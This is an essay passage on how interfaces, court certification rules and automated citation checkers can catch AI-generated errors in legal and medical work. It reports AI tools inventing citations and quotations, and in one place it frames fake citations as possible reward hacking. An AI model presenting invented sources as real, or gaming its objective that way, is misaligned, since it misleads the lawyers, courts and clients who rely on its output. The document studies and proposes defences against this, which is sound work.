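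An interface can also direct checking to the statements most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, people using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using ordinary search. But on a question the tool tended to get wrong, 47% of the people using it chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

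In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool marked figures in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the error-prone question, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked higher-probability figures in green. People did better mainly because they searched again when a figure was marked red.

That result is less encouraging than it looks. The researchers used GPT-3, already an old model, and designed the task so that its errors would tend to have low confidence. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first on the error-prone question, so searching again produced the right figure by design. Outside the laboratory, a user who asks the same model again may get the same error, as Steven Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

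### Links that nobody opens

People seldom open the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries shown above the search results, link to their sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview, counting only the first three sources for each summary. Most searches have little at stake, so the inequality would predict few clicks. A lawyer preparing a filing has more reason to check the sources.

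But people also open few links when checking is the task. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied, mostly rating the systems above 4 out of 5. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while they worked and opened at least one source in 63.8% of cases, so people may check more when someone is watching.

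Opening a source helped, but less than one might expect. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened one also spent about twice as long on the question. The links led to whole web pages, so a user could open the right page and still miss the relevant line. In the inequality, such a link has a low q and a high C.

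The main objection to showing sources is that citations make an answer seem authoritative even if nobody reads them. Participants told Kim and colleagues that answers with sources seemed more credible. Their confidence after seeing a wrong answer averaged 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without. Professionals may be just as susceptible. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a study of physicians assessing answers to difficult medical questions, found that the physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations.

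A long list of references is poor evidence of careful research. In tests by Ouyang and Narechania, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ten references every time, which the researchers attribute to a fixed setting. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. The six models showed no clear relationship between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were, though six is too few to rule one out.

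A citation makes a statement quicker to check, but it may also lower the user's estimate of p, the probability of error in the inequality. If she sees a citation and concludes that a statement with a 2% chance of error has only a 0.5% chance, she won't open the link, even though checking would take only 20 seconds.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some reason to think that unread sources do little harm. When the AI was wrong, people who ignored their sources answered correctly 24.2% of the time, slightly more than the 19.5% when answers had no sources. People chose whether to click, however, so this comparison wasn't randomized. All the links were also real and relevant. A tool that attaches impressive links to false statements could do more harm, but the experiment didn't test one.

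### How often the citations are wrong

In 2024, vendors of legal research tools were promoting retrieval as a way to prevent invented citations. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that it "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". That year, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source for a claim the source didn't support.

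Each of the legal tools hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of its answers, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately, while Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. One Westlaw answer attributed a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. These rates are for that year's products and are not a guide to current ones, but the ways the tools failed are still worth knowing.

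*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a later study, compared the model's citations on orthopedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail. A small typing error was enough to fail a citation, so many of the failed citations may have pointed to real papers. But the study did not examine whether the papers supported the claims, so the share that a surgeon could rely on may be below 49.34%. ChatGPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may do better.

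*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a medical tool, returned invented citations. The paper suggests that OpenEvidence may search existing collections of literature, while the other tools let the language model write the reference. If so, how a tool produces its references matters more than which model it uses, because software that copies a reference from a database record can't cite a paper that doesn't exist, though it can still choose an irrelevant one.

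Better models and databases should make nonexistent sources rare, but claims that their cited sources don't support are likely to persist for longer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* cites SourceCheckup, an evaluation of whether the sources in medical answers supported the statements attached to them. Answers with valid links still contained unsupported statements, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

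### Omissions and misleading quotations

Links run from statements to sources, so a fact the AI left out has no link. A doctor could open every link in a summary, find nothing wrong, and still miss an omitted fact. The same is true of a medical note linked to a recording of the visit.

Traceable Text partly addresses omissions by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary covers. The unmarked passages are the ones it left out. This is practical for a 300-word note like those in the study. In a record of several hundred pages, nearly everything would be unmarked, so the reader would still have to read it all.

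*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes software that builds each summary from a fixed set of questions about the patient's disease, in this case heart failure. A design like this could show a blank wherever the software found no answer, so a doctor could notice the gap. It can't alert the doctor to a missing fact that none of the questions cover.

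*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit more generally. The paper's system answers questions about food and disease from a large database of relationships that software extracted from scientific papers. A user can notice when the system fails to retrieve something she knows about, and she can look at the source when it retrieves something new to her. But if the system fails to retrieve a fact she doesn't know, she can't tell from the screen that the fact exists.

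Accurate quotations can also mislead. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 US Supreme Court decision, set the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but Lexis+ AI presented the test as current law when Magesh and colleagues asked. A word-for-word quotation from *Casey*, linked to the right page, would still have matched its source. Judgments also set out arguments that the court goes on to reject, and these can read like rulings when quoted out of context.

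One of the food scientists who tried VArify read a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound from turmeric. The source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. She found the error because the claim seemed improbable to her and the display showed enough of the source to explain it. With a shorter excerpt, or less knowledge of blueberries, she might have missed it. It helps to show more of the surrounding text and to state whether a legal case is still good law, but every extra line takes time to read and raises C again.

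### What would make it a forcing function

Showing the source of each statement is not a forcing function on its own, because a user can file the document without opening any of the links. Designers could make it one by adding a condition that either the AI tool or the user must meet.

A condition on the tool is the more reliable of the two. Before showing a quotation, software can check that it appears letter for letter in a stored copy of the source and withhold it if it doesn't, so an invented quotation can't appear, however rushed the user is. Taking citations only from database records also rules out nonexistent sources. But both methods work only for copied text. Checking whether a paraphrase matches its source requires another model's judgment, which can be wrong, as some of the links in Traceable Text were.

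Requiring users to review the evidence before they see an answer can catch some of the remaining errors. VArify first shows a summary and a diagram of the retrieved evidence, and reveals the AI's answer only after the user ticks a box stating that she has reviewed them. Six people with experience in food science tried it. One looked through the diagram before ticking the box, one found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether VArify reduced overreliance. A user can tick the box without looking at anything, and the evidence summary may contain errors because a language model writes it.

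A stricter design could keep each AI statement out of the document until the user selects the words in the source that support it. The user could still select irrelevant words to get past the step, or a passage that is misleading out of context.

Selecting a passage might take a minute, so a lawyer would need 40 minutes for a brief with 40 factual statements. If 2% of the statements are wrong and each error loses her an hour, the checks would save her about 43 minutes on average, barely more than they take. At a 0.5% error rate, they would save her about 11 minutes, and considering only her own time, she would be right to resent the requirement. But if the full loss to the client, the opponent and the court is ten hours per error, the same checks at that 0.5% rate would save 108 minutes. A requirement is easiest to defend when checking is worthwhile for everyone together but not for the person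 who has to do it.

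## Making professionals certify that they checked

A court can require a check that isn't worth the lawyer's own time, but it also needs a way to know that the lawyer did it. Most courts that have acted on AI rely on a signed statement from the filer, and investigate whether it is true only if something seems wrong.

### "I checked" and "I used AI"

Certification is a signed statement that the signer has checked the content, while disclosure is a statement that the filer used AI. Either statement can be true without the other. In *Perez v. Evans*, a 2025 case in New York, a man without a lawyer stated seventeen times that he had used ChatGPT to write his objections, but they contained invented citations and quotations. The judge imposed no sanctions, partly because the man had admitted using ChatGPT, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of AI orders.

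Disclosure can help a judge decide which filings to examine closely, but it prevents nothing unless someone then examines them. The federal court for northern Texas requires disclosure on the first page of a brief, under its own heading, according to Yeary's (2026) survey of disclosure orders.

Other judges require both disclosure and certification. One federal judge in the District of Colorado applies a *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* that requires every filing to disclose "the use, or non-use, of generative AI". Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If AI wrote any of it, each of them must also certify that "the filer or another human" reviewed that text for accuracy and that the cited cases are real.

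Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires filers to disclose when they use AI in preparing a document, but requires certification only when AI drafted part of it. According to Ropes & Gray, using AI for research does not require certification. A lawyer who asked a chatbot for cases and put them into his own brief, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*, might therefore not have to certify anything.

### From one judge's order to statewide rules

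Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, issued the first well-known order in May 2023, days after Schwartz admitted that his cases were invented. Starr required lawyers to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case, before they had written their briefs. It had to state either that AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

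American courts have since issued about 300 orders on AI, and they differ widely. Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a Pennsylvania judge who required both disclosure and certification, and a Texas chief judge who only reminded filers of their existing duties. Federal judges in western North Carolina ordered lawyers to certify with every brief that they had not used AI to prepare it, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

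In 2026 whole states and a federal appeals court took up the idea. Florida's Supreme Court amended its Rule 2.515, effective 15 June, so that anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (Ambrogi, 2026). In June, Connecticut's state judges required filers to independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

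The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, approved its rule on AI in court documents on 20 November, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Filers must confirm that a human checked the document, including whether the decisions it cites support the argument, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026). In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court has proposed that filers "thoroughly review" AI-generated content and certify that they did so. The Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that the committee took comments until 24 November.

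| Rule | What the filer must check | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | That authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately | In force |
| Connecticut | Citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Issued June 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | That authorities exist, quotations are accurate and decisions support the argument | In force from January 2027 |
| Pennsylvania | AI-generated content, including citations, quotations and summaries of law | Proposed |

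All four rules apply to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers. Their wording matters more as errors shift from nonexistent sources to real ones that don't support the point. Citing a nonexistent source clearly breaks Florida's rule, but a lawyer who cites a real case that doesn't support his point could argue that he "accurately cited" it. He couldn't make that argument under the Tenth Circuit's rule.

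In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, wrote that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The court found 16 fabricated quotations in one reply brief, nearly all attributed to real decisions. It also found five other serious misstatements, including one that cited a decision as reversing a penalty it had upheld. A lawyer could have truthfully certified that every case in the court's list of errors existed.

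### How many cases there are

Most counts of invented material in court come from one public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, run by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. For each decision, it records the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of fabrication and any penalty. At the end of 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026).

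These figures imply about 70 decisions up to the end of 2024, about 640 in 2025, and nearly 1,500 additions in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The additions may include older decisions that Charlotin found late, so they don't show how many decisions courts wrote in 2026.

The database's growth has also stopped accelerating. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 on 4 June, so Charlotin was adding about 160 decisions a month before that date and about 150 a month after it. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin has found a worldwide decrease in such cases this year, which he credits to greater awareness and better models.

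The list covers decisions about content that generative AI made up, usually citations. Charlotin cautions, in a description that beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, that the list does not track the "(necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations". A filing appears only if somebody notices the fabrication, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If an opponent spots an invented case and the parties then settle, the list may never include that filing.

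The total also mixes professionals with members of the public. In February 2026, Elrod counted 239 cases in which American lawyers were responsible.

### The argument that certification fails

Critics of certification argue that lawyers already have a duty to check, that a careless lawyer will sign the new statement as carelessly as the old one, and that invented citations have multiplied despite the orders.

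The duty to check a filing largely exists already. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a federal judge's order in the Northern District of Illinois, does little more than tell filers to follow that rule and others like it. In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) asks of Florida's new wording, "Shouldn't that go without saying?" She regards invented citations as a problem of competence, which courts should address through education and penalties under the existing rules.

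The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in 2024. It had proposed that filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many thought the existing rules were enough. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. Two years later Elrod described the problem as "getting worse—not better", but the court could still fine the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 without a special rule.

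The Tenth Circuit adopted a rule that overlaps with an existing duty. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings but that violations continue, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The overlap is smaller in some state courts. Florida previously required a certificate only from lawyers, and that certificate did not cover whether the cited authorities existed.

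There is strong evidence that people sign carelessly when only an ordinary signature is required. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing briefs with AI-generated errors. One of them explained that he had checked no quotations or citations because none had drawn his attention, and that he had relied on the colleagues who wrote the briefs. None of the five checked the briefs properly, perhaps because each could assume that another had done it.

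But those lawyers signed under the general rule, and supporters of certification hope a specific statement will work better. A lawyer would find it harder to sign "I have confirmed that these cases exist" absent-mindedly than to sign a signature block whose legal meaning they learned years ago. *Lexos* can't show whether a specific statement would make enough lawyers stop and check.

A specific statement can also be false when everyone involved is sincere. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal quoted in Reason, a lawyer used AI to add material to a brief during breaks in another trial. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify it. She had checked an earlier draft and thought he had verified the additions himself. If they had been asked on a form whether a human had reviewed the AI's text, either might have answered yes.

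### What rising counts can show

The rise in cases is the weakest part of the argument. The number of documented cases depends on three things:

Documented cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing fabrications × share that courts detect and write about

Suppose that over two years the number of AI-assisted filings triples, detection doubles, and certification halves the share of filings that contain fabrications. The number of documented cases would still triple, because 3 × 2 × ½ = 3. Certification would have prevented half of the fabricated filings but would look useless in the database. The decrease that Charlotin reports is likewise not evidence that certificates work, since models have improved and lawyers have heard more about the danger.

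A fair test would compare courts that require certification with similar courts that don't, before and after the requirement began. Researchers would need to draw filings at random from both groups and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Otherwise a court that watches more closely for invented cases would appear to have more of them.

A study would also need many filings. If 1% of filings contained a nonexistent source and certification cut that to 0.5%, the study would need about 4,700 filings with certification and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can do most of the lookups, so a study of this size is feasible.

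No published study appears to have made this comparison. Florida might be a good place to make it, because its new rule replaced a patchwork of local court orders. Researchers could sample filings from before June 2026 and compare the areas that had an order with any that did not. They would have to account for the fact that courts may have adopted orders because they had seen more fabrications. The Eastern District of Texas, for instance, had a verification rule only for people without lawyers until October 2025, when it extended the rule to everyone. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* reports that the court had seen a growing number of unverified AI filings.

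### The case for a special rule

A certification rule can be useful even if it creates no new duty, because it tells people about an existing one. The benefit is probably greatest for people without lawyers, who are bound by Rule 11 but may never have heard of it. The New York decisions in the tracker involve many such people, and judges often let them off with a warning because they had no legal training. A plain statement on the filing form would warn them before they file.

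Another reason is uniformity, which Florida's court gave as its main aim because lawyers there had faced different disclosure and certification requirements in different local courts. The benefit is real, but part of it is clearing up confusion that earlier AI orders had caused.

A specific rule can also make penalties easier to impose. Under Rule 11, a court may have to decide what inquiry was reasonable in the circumstances, but under Florida's rule it can just check whether the cited case exists. The Florida rule expressly allows sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal, after notice and a chance to be heard. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived or strike the document.

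Courts already had much of this power. In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected an appeal in *Moore v. City of Del City* and, as an alternative ground, dismissed it as a sanction for misusing AI. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed a court-appointed lawyer who had used AI to draft a criminal defendant's briefs, and denied him payment for the appeal.

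Perhaps the best argument for a special rule is that it can name the person who must do the checking. The court in *Del Biaggio* held that the lawyer's plan would have been improper even if the paralegal had checked everything, because the lawyer had to review the main authorities himself. It relied on California State Bar guidance that requires a lawyer to review AI output, and on an earlier decision that lawyers must read the cases they cite. The Colorado order, by contrast, accepts review by "another human". A careful paralegal may find more errors than a hurried lawyer, but paralegals may be less likely to notice when an accurate quotation is misleading out of context.

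### Why some courts reject disclosure

The case for requiring disclosure of AI use is weaker than the case for requiring certification. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, is that courts should not require filers to disclose AI use in a pleading. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Chicago, had already withdrawn his own AI order after about a year. According to Law360's tracker, he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

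Legal databases and word processors now include AI features, so many honest lawyers would have to disclose AI use in almost every filing. If nearly every brief carries the same notice, the notice no longer helps a judge decide which briefs to examine. A disclosure requirement may also tempt lawyers to hide their use of AI if they expect judges to think less of their work.

The legal objections have been less successful. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that a court rejected a challenge to an AI order, apparently the Colorado one, as "without merit". According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, the Sixth Circuit has held that a court can order lawyers to reveal how they used AI without breaching the confidentiality of their work or their advice to clients.

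A narrower approach is to require certification only when there is reason for suspicion. The District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026) lets the court make a party swear which tool it used and which passages the tool wrote, and swear that the filer personally verified each authority. Most filers never have to make the statement, so it is less likely to become routine, but this approach doesn't prevent the first invented case from being filed.

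### Do penalties deter?

A certificate works partly by reminding lawyers that they can be punished, but many of the fines are small. The lawyers in *Mata* and their firm paid $5,000, and the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* paid $1,500. In 2025 a New York judge fined another lawyer $1,000 and referred him to a grievance committee.

Suppose a brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented citation, a court would notice it half the time, and the fine is $2,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $50. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each would take the lawyer 100 minutes, worth $500 at $300 an hour. The fine would have to reach $20,000 before it alone made checking worthwhile.

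A lawyer can lose much more than the fine, and may have to pay the opponent's costs, lose clients or face suspension. In *Grymes Development v. Fodera*, a New York court fined a lawyer $2,000, ordered him to reimburse the other side's legal fees, and permanently denied his motion. The client bears some of that harm, even without knowing how the lawyer worked, which is a serious drawback of the case-ending sanctions in the new rules.

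Penalties also have little effect on a lawyer who doesn't expect to find an error. In *Ader v. Ader*, another New York case, the opposing side accused the defence lawyers of filing invented citations and asked the court to punish them. The defence's written response contained even more hallucinated citations than the original filing. The lawyers admitted that nobody had reviewed the response for accuracy, because they had seen it as "a minimal matter".

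Some lawyers may also have fewer resources for checking. A study of 114 cases by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that the lawyers responsible overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Such firms may have nobody to review a draft and may subscribe to fewer databases, as Schwartz's firm did. But many American lawyers work in small firms, so the finding doesn't by itself prove that small-firm lawyers make this error more often.

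### Compared with a click

Certification is not a forcing function, because a lawyer can sign the certificate while an invented case is still in the brief. This is true even if the court can strike any filing that lacks a certificate, as Broderick's rule allows.

The closest hospital comparison is a single click to confirm the patient's identity, which cut wrong-patient orders by 16%. Certification may be less effective, because the hospital screen showed details that could reveal the error, while a certificate gives the lawyer no new information.

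Some certification rules don't interrupt the lawyer. In California, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* treats filing as certifying accuracy. Florida attaches its statement to the signature that filings already carry. A lawyer who missed the announcement of the rule could file as before, without seeing any prompt. Colorado's separate certificate is at least a distinct step, but if lawyers attach the same page to every filing, it may soon become as automatic as the signature.

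A court can require more than a signature on a certificate. After a filing in *Button v. Doherty* included nonexistent cases, Judge John Cronan ordered the plaintiffs to certify, if they used AI again, that they had personally reviewed their authorities, and to describe how. A person who has checked can answer in a sentence, but one who hasn't must either check or make up an answer. Requiring a description is closer than a signature to having doctors type the patient's details, which cut errors by 40%. But software could check those details against the record, while a court would have to investigate to find out whether "I looked up each case on Westlaw" is true. A link to each judgment or an attached copy would give the court something it could check directly.

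## Refusing documents whose citations cannot be found

A court can refuse a filing until someone has shown that every case cited in it exists. Of all the safeguards for AI text, this comes closest to a true forcing function. Unlike a certificate, which a lawyer can sign falsely, this requirement can't be met if no court issued the judgment she cites. It works however tired or hopeful she is, as long as the check doesn't rely on the AI output. Lawyers and researchers have proposed enforcing it with hyperlinks, attached copies or automatic lookups.

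### Links, copies and lookups

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, published a model "Hyperlink Rule" in *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (National Law Review, 2025). The rule would require every citation to a case, statute or regulation to include a working link to an official government source or a reputable database that the court can use. A lawyer working from an AI draft would have to find each cited source to link to it. Roberts expects this search to expose invented cases before the court sees them, because they have no page to link to. Judges and clerks could also open each authority with a click.

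The model rule has four exceptions. People without lawyers are exempt unless the court orders otherwise. A lawyer can skip a link by certifying in good faith that the authority is not reasonably available in electronic form, that the court's filing system can't handle links, or that the rule would be an undue burden because of the office's technology "or other good cause". Roberts criticizes AI certificates for changing "paperwork, not practice", but three of his four exceptions rely on a lawyer's certification. The rule doesn't require anyone to test the links, so a brief with dead links would be accepted unless a clerk or the filing software opened them.

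In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter proposes that lawyers download each case as they read it and submit the copies with the brief in an "authentication folder". The court's filing system would compare the brief's table of authorities with the folder and reject the filing if any citation had no matching case.

When the court in *Mata* ordered copies of the cited cases, Steven Schwartz submitted six judgments that ChatGPT had written. Software that only matched citations to attachments could have accepted all six, contrary to Walter's argument that an invented case could never pass because it "would have no text". To catch them, the software would have to compare each copy with an outside record, such as a legal database.

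A court with access to such a record could look up most citations itself and ask for copies only of the cases it can't find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI systems can do this. The lawyer would file as usual, software would search for each cited case, and a clerk would see which ones the software couldn't find. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the same Princeton researchers suggest that courts explore screening documents at or before filing.

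No court appears to refuse filings automatically when a citation fails a lookup. New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, comes closest to the hyperlink rule. Since 2020 it has required links to documents already filed in the same case, and its judges may also require links to legal authorities. In spring 2026, Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reported that nobody had formally implemented Roberts's proposal, though Roberts said several judges were interested. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* relays a second-hand claim that Illinois will be the first court system to adopt it, but the Law360 article mentions no such plan. The Princeton researchers point to an automatic screening tool that Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced, but it looks for defects in default judgments, not invented citations.

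### How a citation checker works

Law firms can already buy software that looks up citations. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists several products, some of them free. The products' methods differ, but a full check has six steps. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)".

1. Extract. The software finds every citation in the document, along with any quotation from the case and the claim that the case is meant to support.
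2. Parse. It splits the citation into parts. Here 995 is the volume, F.2d is the series of law reports, 348 is the first page, and 352–53 are the pages the writer relies on. The brackets give the court and the year.
3. Look up. It searches a database for that volume, series and page. Many tools use CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions run by a nonprofit.
4. Compare names and dates. The lookup succeeds in this example, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so the citation fails.
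5. Match quotations. It searches the opinion for the quoted words, allowing for cuts and changes that the writer has marked, and checks the page number.
6. Judge support. It decides whether the opinion supports the claim.

A match at the fourth step is strong evidence that the case exists, but a failed lookup is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the database may be incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study that extracted 40,840 citations from AI output, therefore recorded any legal citation that CourtListener couldn't match as "unverifiable" instead of fabricated.

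The software also has to compare all the details of a citation together. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier research in which invented academic references often combined real authors with fictitious titles. A search for the author's name alone would find a real person without showing that the paper exists.

Software can match a quotation mechanically if it has the full text of the opinion, but it often doesn't. In the Princeton tests, 19.9% of the opinions that AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

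Unlike the earlier steps, the last one can't be settled with certainty, because whether a case supports a claim is a matter of judgment. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test set of 3,396 claims about legal decisions, labels each claim as supported by the decision, refuted by it or absent from it. Some of the false claims add a plausible detail, such as the length of a prison sentence, to an otherwise accurate account. Lawyers also disagree in good faith about how far a precedent extends, so software that refused briefs at this step would be deciding part of the dispute.

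Liu and colleagues measured how well AI systems carry out the whole process. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had decided. The systems could search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Newer models may do better on both measures.

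GPT-5 was best at catching errors that a lookup can expose. In their earlier summary, Liu and colleagues reported that it caught every nonexistent citation and 97.1% of the mismatched case names. In the later paper, GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the claims that misrepresented a case, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. For many cases, the official page numbers are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

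Thorough checking also takes a lot of computation. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts had two or fewer citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at that rate would take thousands of steps.

### Why most flags could be wrong

As with hospital alerts, even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a court system receives 5,000 briefs containing 100,000 citations in total, and 0.5% of the citations are fabricated. A checker that catches 95% of the fabricated citations and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones would flag 475 fabricated citations and 1,990 real ones.

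| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Real | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 flags are correct, or about 19%, so a flag alone is poor grounds for accusing a lawyer of inventing a case. The checker is still useful, because a clerk who follows up the flags examines 2,465 citations instead of 100,000 and misses only 25 fabricated ones.

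A flagged citation is also poor grounds for rejecting a brief. If 2% of valid citations were falsely flagged at random, an honest brief with 20 citations would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98²⁰). A court that rejected every flagged brief would turn away about a third of honest briefs of that length, some of them on the last day for filing. Like the hospital block on warfarin, this rule could seriously harm people who had made no error.

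Two percent may also be optimistic. In the Princeton test, CourtListener returned nothing for 132 real citations, or roughly one in ten if the test excerpts had a typical number of citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, flagged 65.9% of these real citations as fabricated. GPT-5 flagged only 25%, because it often searched other sources first.

A more complete database would help more than better detection of fabrications. If the checker in the example caught all 500 fabricated citations instead of 475, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 19% to 20%. If it still caught 475 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of real citations instead of 2%, the share would rise to 83%.

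A flag should therefore prompt the filer to supply the document. According to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), users of Clearbrief, a drafting program for lawyers, can already upload a copy of a case to complete the check when the program can't display it because it is available only on Westlaw or another closed service.

If the court did the same, and filers could supply copies for 95% of the real cases that the software flagged, about 100 real citations would remain unresolved, along with the 475 fabricated ones. About 83% of the unresolved citations would then be fabricated. If each copy took five minutes to find and attach, filers would spend about 166 hours responding to false flags, or 21 minutes for each fabricated citation stopped. These figures assume that nobody uploads a fabricated judgment. To catch one, a clerk would have to check each copy against the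 issuing court's docket, its official list of the documents in a case, which would take more time.

The court could also record the brief as received on time and give the lawyer a few days to resolve the flags before a judge reads it. That would still keep invented cases from reaching the judge, and no one would miss a deadline because a real case was missing from the database.

### The argument for a gate

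The case for checking citations before a court accepts a document rests on four premises:

1. A case that no court decided is missing from every reliable record of court decisions.
2. Software or a clerk can consult such a record before the court accepts the document.
3. A lawyer who has to produce each source will discover that an invented case doesn't exist.
4. Stopping an invented case at this point costs less than dealing with it later.

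The first premise is true almost by definition. The main objection to the second is that many real decisions are missing from the records a court can search cheaply. Some decisions never appear in the official law reports, and lawyers cite them by a Westlaw number that a free database may not recognize. AI may make this problem more common. Liu and colleagues found that the cases GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, which had been cited a median of more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105.

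Human error also causes failed lookups. The Princeton system found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before chatbots were in use, including a brief that cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. Rejecting that brief would have been a harsh penalty for one wrong digit, while a query would have let the lawyer correct it. Asking for the cited document deals with both unpublished decisions and typing errors.

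The third premise is more doubtful. Tyler Maulsby, who represented Schwartz in *Mata*, objected in Law360 that AI can invent a web address as easily as a case. This is a good objection to a rule that only requires a link, but it is weaker if the court's software opens each link, accepts only addresses on trusted sites, and checks that the case there has the right name and citation.

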